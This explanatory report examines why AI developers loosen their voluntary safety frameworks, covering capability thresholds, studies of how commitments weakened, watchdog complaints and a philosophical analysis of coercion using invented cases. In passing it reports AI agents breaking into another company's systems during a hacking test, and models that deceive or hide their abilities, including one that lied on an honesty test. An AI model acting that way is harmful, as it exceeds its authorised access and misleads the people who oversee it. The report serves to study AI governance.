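# Why AI companies weaken their voluntary safety commitments: competition, government coercion and other causes

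## What AI companies promised, and who can change the promises

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about their own conduct and that no law requires. These companies build large general-purpose AI models, and the promises cover what they will do as the models become more dangerous: how they will test for harmful abilities, what protections they will add, when they will hold a model back, and what they will not let customers do with it. Companies made many of the best-known promises in 2023 and 2024 and have since loosened a good number of them. People who follow the industry disagree about why. Some blame competition or investors. Others blame governments, which have made their own demands and have regulated less than many expected. Others accept the companies' own explanation, which is often that they now understand the risks better.

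Three developers matter most here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs later. A few outside bodies check on the companies but cannot order them to do anything. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits it with first proposing the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted. SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades the companies' frameworks. GovAI is an institute that researches AI governance, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models.

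### Three kinds of promise

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser dangers, such as political manipulation, by other means.

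In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark was deliberately aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. The frameworks' wording is better evidence of how binding they are. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious steps, such as pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

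A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model, like the terms of service for any other software. Its rules don't depend on how capable the model is, so it needs no capability thresholds and applies from the day a customer signs up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Limits on military use are usage restrictions, whether a company writes them into its general terms or into a contract with a defence ministry.

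Joint pledges are promises that several companies make together, usually with a government as host. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models for security before release, internally and with outside experts. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced a broader pledge by 16 companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in words that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. On paper, this second promise is as strong as anything in the companies' own frameworks.

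### One if-then commitment, step by step

Safety frameworks rely mainly on what Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, called conditional or "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must have certain safeguards. Anthropic chose this form because it was writing rules for dangers that did not yet exist. In 2023 its models could do little more than chat. The form also made the promises easier to make, since the company did not need the demanding safeguards until a model reached the specified level.

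OpenAI's rules on hacking make a good example, because the company had to apply them in August 2026.

They start with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI set two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks small, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a stated goal.

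OpenAI then runs automated tests on each new frontier model before release. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive work by human experts. The committee then uses all the evidence to judge whether the model has reached a threshold, and no test score is decisive on its own.

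OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must do so during development, even if it doesn't plan a release, because outsiders might steal the model and the model itself might misbehave inside the company.

A pause commitment is a promise to delay training or release until the required safeguards are in place. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. Anthropic also had a pause commitment, and described its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

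OpenAI's safety commitments include a competitor clause, a term that makes a promise depend on what rival developers do. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards. It must then disclose the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a similar clause in a footnote of Anthropic's earlier policy.

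On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as something the framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, on the company's latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted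 the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after reaching a threshold in its framework, and said that doing so greatly set back its research. This is evidence that such commitments can affect a company's conduct, but it is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new security standard. The two-week pause also followed an embarrassing incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. It is difficult to say how much of the delay was due to the framework and how much to the break-in. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards were enough and when to start again.

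### Who can change the promises

A company can rewrite its safety framework through its own internal procedure. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust cannot veto the changes. It has more formal power over a narrower matter. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are risky anyway, the trust must explicitly approve the report that makes the case.

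The public is told about changes but has no say in them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. The policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026, counting those in its public history (Anthropic, 2026) and version 3.4 of July 2026.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind released the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, adding a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, finds the section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement and answers to few outsiders.

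Customers bargain over usage policies in a way they don't over commitments such as Anthropic's bioweapons threshold. A company can rewrite its standard terms for everybody, but a large customer negotiates its own contract, which may permit things the public policy forbids. That customer may want a particular limit removed and may be worth a great deal of money to the company. It may also be a government, which can apply pressure that other customers can't.

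No signatory can amend the joint pledges alone, and no standing body is responsible for revising or enforcing them. Companies can neglect such a pledge without changing its text. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the Seoul commitments and had still not published the framework they promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

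### What a broken promise costs

When no law enforces a promise, the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment gave the company more reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms respond to public criticism particularly when it affects their hiring or their relations with regulators. Employees are also best placed to notice a breach. Anthropic lets its staff report one anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

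Still, the penalty is uncertain, and some companies seem willing to risk it. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document reporting how a developer tested a model and what it found. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and that the final version of August 2025 no longer had them.

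Breaking a promise also damages the credibility of later promises, including those of other companies. After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers had stopped giving any weight to safety commitments from AI laboratories. A company deciding whether to break a promise has little reason to count all of that damage, since its rivals bear some of it.

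Laws have begun to make some of these promises enforceable. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents to satisfy such laws. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements, and concern for its reputation is still the main pressure on it to follow them.

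### Erosion in text and in conduct

Erosion here means removing, weakening or not keeping a commitment, whatever the cause. It includes cases where a company drops a promise because the promise turned out to be badly designed, so the word does not imply blame.

A company can weaken a commitment by rewriting it or by failing to keep it, and often one happens without the other. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it weakened its promises about future models but, Williams and Freund found, lowered none of the protections already in place. In the case of its missing model card, xAI left the promise unchanged but did not keep it.

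Companies sometimes change a commitment after failing to meet it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several instances in which it had not fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal. It then extended the deadline to six months, reasoning that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but an outsider who saw only the new deadline could not have told whether the change was sensible or merely convenient, and would not have known about the lapse if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

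Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, but outsiders mostly cannot see how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it has written down. Much of the public evidence that companies have weakened their commitments is therefore about changes in the wording of their policies.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, although nobody was forcing it to. On the same day the US defence secretary told the company to drop its limits on military use, and Anthropic kept the core of those limits under threat. These decisions don't fit the idea that companies simply give way to whoever pushes hardest.

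## How far the commitments have weakened

Decisions Anthropic made on one day in February 2026 drew most of the attention, but researchers have also tried to measure how commitments changed across the industry. Some compared successive versions of the safety frameworks, and others looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. They generally found that commitments have weakened, though less uniformly than readers might conclude from the headline numbers.

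### Changes in the wording

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed count. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve developers' safety frameworks, split them into individual commitments and traced each one from version to version. A commitment could be anything the company undertook to do, from what it "must" do to what it "may" do. Zhu counted a change only if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a bad test result.

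This produced 710 entries from twelve pairs of successive versions. The pairs come from seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI), because the other five have published only one version. Four pairs are xAI's, and one of those is two drafts, ten days apart, that differ by a single change.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. The other 76 strengthened the commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, the share of weakenings drops to about 48%.

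Whether to count newly added commitments depends on the question. They don't matter when measuring what happened to existing promises, because a new promise does not restore a different one that someone relied on. Of the roughly 540 commitments in the earlier versions, about 43% were weakened, about the same number stayed the same, and the rest became stronger. The 75% figure is the share weakened among only the commitments that changed.

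The 48% figure is the fairer measure of whether the frameworks as a whole now require less of companies, because it includes the additions. It still doesn't settle the question, because a count treats all promises as equal. Anthropic's promise to pause training until its security was good enough counts the same as Microsoft's promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, which became every twelve. A third of the additions also come from a single document, Meta's revision of April 2026. An explanation of why companies loosen their promises has to account for the 230 weakenings, whatever the companies added.

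The tilt towards weakening does not depend on any one company. The 75% share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one of the seven is left out. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening whenever it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Individual revisions vary much more. Weakenings made up 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments in OpenAI's 2025 revision and 56 of the 60 in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but only 6 of 16 in Google DeepMind's latest revision and 11 of 24 in Meta's.

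The frameworks were not very demanding to begin with. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, and calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among them would score 54%. Each company could therefore promise much more just by adopting commitments that its competitors had already put in writing.

### What the companies announced

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a weakening from a sensible adaptation when a company publishes no list of changes. Zhu measured how often companies disclose their changes by recording, for each one, whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of it.

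xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 changes, additions included. By a strict standard, under which the company must identify the change and its direction, 64% went undisclosed. By a lenient standard, under which it is enough to mention the kind of commitment that changed, the figure was 30%.

One change in Google DeepMind's 2025 revision falls between the two standards. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it removed the only number from one of them. OpenAI's revision that year had a plainer omission. Its 2023 framework promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The new version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this.

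By the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mention the commitments they weaken about as often as those they strengthen, but they more often omit the direction of the change when they weaken one.

The statistical evidence for the 70–52 gap is also weaker than it looks. Zhu's test treats changes within the same revision as independent, and Zhu warns elsewhere in the study that this overstates precision. Still, the gap appears in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about the new rules than the old ones.

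A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Claude models also recoded the material to test reliability, and Zhu rechecked the entries on which they disagreed. No second person independently coded any of the material.

This final round of checking lowered the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75%, but it cut the lenient rate of undisclosed change from 53% to 30%. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore fairly solid, while the disclosure rates depend heavily on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and none. Agreement among models of one family is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because the models may share misreadings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for more of the changes than any other company.

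### Promises to the White House

Comparing texts cannot show whether companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of how companies acted on the White House pledges of July 2023. Sixteen companies made these pledges, seven at first and nine later.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence of a yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

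On average, companies had public evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. But Apple had signed a year after the first group and had only five months to show results.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results table, because Palantir counts as 0% in the abstract and 100% in the table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored 0%.

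A company scored zero when the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so a zero does not mean that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling them.

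The study is best read as a measure of what companies could show they had done to keep their promises about a year and a half after the first of them signed. It covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether their record was getting better or worse.

### Promises to stop

None of the White House commitments required a company to stop anything. The broadest assessment of pause commitments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

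The index's main finding on commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. The reviewers said Anthropic had replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They objected to OpenAI's competitor clause on similar grounds, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

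These are expert judgements, and the index attributes several to a single reviewer each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

Both objections are stronger against the grades than against the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks. Zhu's tracing supports that finding for Meta. Meta changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" in its earlier framework to "Deploy with mitigations" in the new one, and listed the change openly.

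Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, and it added 57 commitments in the same revision. A company's overall record can improve while it loosens its promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company may also still act on a pause commitment that it has weakened. Two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and cited its framework.

### Alleged violations

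The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' policies and of cases where it believes a company broke its own rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, describes the main entries.

The case with the fullest public record concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that the rating also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or hiding its abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

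OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in testing, though OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

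The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were now. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review. The break-in involved newer models, so it does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had needed the safeguards, but it makes OpenAI's February defence much harder to apply to later models.

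Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project infers that users had been running an unannounced model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

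Google had faced a similar complaint in 2025, when critics said it had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had pledged. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers.

xAI's is the clearest case, because its rule contained a number. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, although Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater in models that act on their own. In June 2026, Zhu found, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and gave no account of the change.

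The companies mostly accept the facts but dispute what their promises required, except in the case of Deep Think. No outside body can settle such disputes before a release. The Midas Project's log cannot be used to calculate how often companies break their commitments, because it lists suspected failures but not the releases in which companies followed their rules.

Neither the log nor the larger studies establish that competition caused the pattern, though Gallagher blames it and may be right. Zhu's coders recorded only what had changed between texts. They would give a loosened promise the same code whether the company loosened it to keep up with a rival, to satisfy an investor, or because it had discovered that its old safety test was useless.

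## How to tell coercion, competition and a change of mind apart

You can seldom tell from the text of a new policy why the company changed it. Finding the cause requires knowing how the possible causes differ and what evidence each would leave. Commentators often call them all "pressure", whether they mean a rival's new product, an impatient shareholder or a letter from a minister.

### Six possible causes

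Competitive pressure is the added cost of keeping a commitment when rivals do not keep it. It can arise without anyone threatening the company or asking it for anything. If a company pauses training for three months, the added cost is the revenue it loses when customers leave for a rival, not the wages and rent it would pay even if it were the only AI developer in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure that makes this worse, in which developers that neglect safety do not bear the full consequences because many harms from AI fall on third parties. A company that keeps its commitment therefore pays the whole expense but gets only part of the benefit.

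A company faces investor pressure to weaken a commitment when its funders want more revenue than the commitment allows, or want the revenue sooner. Even a monopolist can face this pressure, because its shareholders may be impatient.

Coercion is a threat to make a company worse off than it is entitled to be unless it changes its conduct. An inducement is an offer, such as a contract, that the company may decline without penalty. Both differ from competition mainly because somebody states the particular change they want. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce, not circumstances, so a chief executive who says that the market "forced" the company to release a model is speaking loosely.

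A regulatory threat is the expectation that a law will follow if companies do not restrain themselves, even if nobody has explicitly threatened one. When that expectation fades, keeping a promise is no more burdensome than before, but it no longer helps the company ward off a law. Outsiders easily miss this cause because nothing visible happens to the company.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and by what steps. A company may revise its threat model because it learns that a danger is smaller than it believed, that the danger arises in another way, or that a safeguard does not work. Companies usually cite this kind of change of mind. It fully explains a change to a commitment only if the company would have made the same change even if nobody outside the company had wanted it.

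### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions. Under these, a ministry coerces a company into dropping a rule if it aims to make the company drop the rule and says it will do something that makes keeping the rule less attractive than dropping it. The company must also believe the ministry and drop the rule at least partly to avoid the announced action.

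These conditions do not separate threats from offers. "We will pay you if you drop the rule" implies "we will not pay you if you keep it", which sounds like a threat. Philosophers therefore ask whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber's victim who keeps her money gets hurt, which is worse than what would normally happen to her, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay a travel agent gets no holiday, which is no worse than what would normally happen, so the agent is making an offer.

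But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is owed. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave would be the moral one.

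In *Coercion* (1987), still the standard starting point, Alan Wertheimer favoured a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which is often a matter of rights. A threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The moral baseline is awkward in business, where few people have a right to a deal. In *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020) examined insurers that charge customers more if they refuse to share personal data. Customers seldom have a right to a particular price, so on Wertheimer's account these insurers would almost never be threatening anyone. They use the status quo as the baseline instead. They also cite a counterexample to Wertheimer, in which a prison threatens to withdraw entertainment from a prisoner who tries to escape. This is surely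 a threat, though no prisoner has a right to entertainment.

Using the status quo as the baseline also has problems. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

Defining coercion by entitlement follows Wertheimer's baseline but leaves out his second condition, which is better treated as a measure of the threat's strength. It also leaves out Nozick's requirement that the threat succeed. Most theorists keep that requirement, but a ministry that threatens a company has done the same thing whether or not the company gives in.

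### Three invented cases

Suppose a company called Tern forbids customers to use its AI model to interrogate prisoners, and a defence ministry wants to use it for that.

In one version, the ministry has bought from Tern for five years and says it will buy elsewhere when the contract expires unless Tern drops the rule. This is a threat on the status quo baseline, because Tern expected a renewal and would lose it, but not on the entitlement baseline, because no supplier has a right to be chosen again.

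On the account that Loi and colleagues take from Nozick, the ministry's purpose also matters. Nozick imagined a factory owner who tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. The owner is giving a warning if a unionised factory would really lose money, but making a threat if the only reason to close it would be to deter the workers. Likewise, a ministry that needs a model for interrogations has its own reason to leave Tern. If the ministry has no prisoners to question and would leave only to make Tern yield, it is making a threat in this sense. On the entitlement baseline, even this is not coercion. Some theorists would find that too lenient, because they hold that a lawful act becomes illegitimate when somebody unduly ties it to a demand, as a blackmailer does.

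In a harsher version, the ministry tells all its contractors, even those that sell it boots, to stop dealing with Tern. Tern now loses customers who wanted to stay. It has no right to their money either, but it plausibly has a right that the government not turn them away without a lawful reason. Whether the ban is coercion depends on whether the ministry has such a reason. If Tern's software had leaked secrets, the ministry would impose the ban whatever Tern's rules on interrogation were. If the ministry offers to lift the ban as soon as Tern drops its rule, security is a doubtful explanation, unless the rule is itself the danger, perhaps because Tern might cut off the model in the middle of an operation. A court later drew a similar line between choosing a vendor and punishing one in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Wertheimer's second condition concerns how hard the ban is to resist.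 Tern can survive losing the contractors if they bring in 2% of its revenue, but probably not if they bring in 60%.

In the mildest version, Tern has never sold anything to the ministry, and the ministry offers it a large contract if it drops the rule. If Tern refuses, its position is unchanged, so the offer is an inducement on both baselines. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying people to take part in medical research, applies Wertheimer's test in the same way. It treats a payment as an added option that the person can still decline.

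A few more facts could change even this case. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better. If the ministry had first blocked Tern's exports and then offered the contract, Tern's position before the offer would no longer be a fair baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion here lies in the blocking, which seems right. The same words would also amount to a threat if the law entitled all bidders to fair treatment and the ministry only wanted a model to sort invoices, because rejecting Tern over its interrogation rule would then leave the company worse off than it is entitled to be.

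There may be no need to choose one baseline for every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. The status quo is often the better baseline for explaining why Tern changed its rule, because a company reacts to a loss whether or not it had a right to what it lost. What the company was entitled to matters for deciding whether the government did wrong. People who argue over whether a company "was coerced" are often asking these two different questions.

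### What each cause predicts

The causes should leave different patterns in the record. The predictions below follow from the definitions, but they are tendencies and may have many exceptions.

| Cause | Who asks for the change | Which clause moves | When | Do rivals move too? | Does the company undo it when the pressure lifts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Nobody | Promises that delay training or release | After a rival's strong release or a rival's own retreat | Yes, usually one after another | Possibly, if rivals accept the same limit |
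| Investor pressure | Current or prospective funders, mostly in private | Promises that delay revenue or exclude rich customers | Around a funding round or share sale | Only those that need similar funding | Possibly, once the company can fund itself |
| Coercion | A party with the power to punish | The clause that party objects to | Between the threat and its deadline | Only if they face or fear the same threat | Likely, if the company still believes in the clause |
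| Inducement | A customer | The clause that blocks the deal, perhaps in one contract only | During negotiations | Those that want the same deal | Possibly, when the contract ends |
| Fading regulatory threat | Nobody | Promises that anticipated the expected law | After a bill fails or a government changes | Yes, at about the same time, within one country | Likely, if a law becomes probable again |
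| Revised threat model | The company's own staff or outside researchers | The clause that the new evidence concerns, in either direction | After the evidence arrives | Those that accept the evidence | No, unless the evidence changes |

Competition and fading regulation both predict that rivals will weaken their commitments too, but the timing and location of those changes can help tell the two causes apart. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. If so, competition should lead companies to weaken their commitments one after another. A failed bill should affect every company under the same government at once, and foreign companies only where they compete with those companies.

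The last column is the least reliable. A company that dropped a commitment under threat may not restore it after the threat has gone, because it has since signed contracts that depend on the change. An investigator can therefore treat a restored commitment as good evidence of outside pressure, but can infer little if the company doesn't restore it.

A company that is really learning should sometimes tighten its rules as well as loosen them. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened commitments, but this is only slight evidence against learning because, as Zhu points out, no theory predicts equal numbers in both directions, and early promises may have been too strict.

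### Process tracing

A table of predictions is most useful when an investigator can check it against a detailed record of one decision, a method political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much a clue can prove. It illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead.

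An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing does not confirm it. One suspect in the story carried a possible murder weapon, which keeps him under suspicion but does not show that he did it. A suspect with no means of striking the blow would be ruled out.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only a little. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", somebody drugged the stable boy by putting opium in his mutton. A maid had brought the dish from Straker's house, so the plan must have begun there. If the origin of the dish had remained unknown, Straker's household would still have been under suspicion.

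Weaker clues, which Collier calls straws in the wind, only make an explanation more or less likely, though several together can matter a good deal. The rarest clues confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. For example, a suspect's timid manner rules him out only if we assume that a timid person could never commit a savage murder.

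The tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, as Bennett (2014) notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*. Bayes' rule compares two explanations by how probable a clue would be under each. The investigator divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the existing odds by the result. In a hoop test, the clue is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true, so its absence counts heavily against the explanation. A smoking gun is almost impossible unless the explanation is true, so its presence strongly supports the explanation.

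### Testing the explanations for Tern's decision

In the earlier version where the ministry targets Tern's other customers, it writes on 2 May that it will bar its contractors from dealing with Tern unless the company lifts its ban on interrogations by 21 May. On 14 May, Tern's board votes to lift the ban. The company announces this on 20 May and says its researchers have found the model less likely than human interrogators to draw out false confessions. A lawsuit later makes the letter, the board's minutes and the company's emails public.

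Timing is a hoop test for coercion, because the threat must have come before the vote. Suppose an investigator puts the chance of finding an earlier threat in the record at 98% if coercion explains the vote, and at 30% if Tern simply changed its mind. The second figure is not lower because ministries make demands of many companies. Finding the letter then multiplies the odds of coercion over a change of mind by about 3.3. Finding no earlier threat would have divided those odds by about 35.

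Similarly, the company's own explanation can be true only if the study existed before the vote. Tern's researchers had finished it in March, so a change of mind also remains possible.

Then the investigator finds an email that the chief executive sent on 13 May, saying that the ban would stay if it were not for the letter. Such an email might turn up 20% of the time if coercion explains the vote and 1% of the time if it does not, so finding it multiplies the odds of coercion by 20. Not finding it would have lowered those odds by only about a fifth. These percentages are invented, and a real investigator could only guess at them, but with somewhat different figures, finding the email would still change the odds much more than not finding it.

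Tern's researchers had recommended allowing interrogations only with a lawyer present, but the board lifted the ban completely, which was what the ministry wanted. Even if the study would have persuaded Tern to relax the ban, it does not explain why the board lifted it completely.

Competition by itself looks weak. A rival called Petrel had allowed interrogations for a year, and Tern had lost no customers over it.

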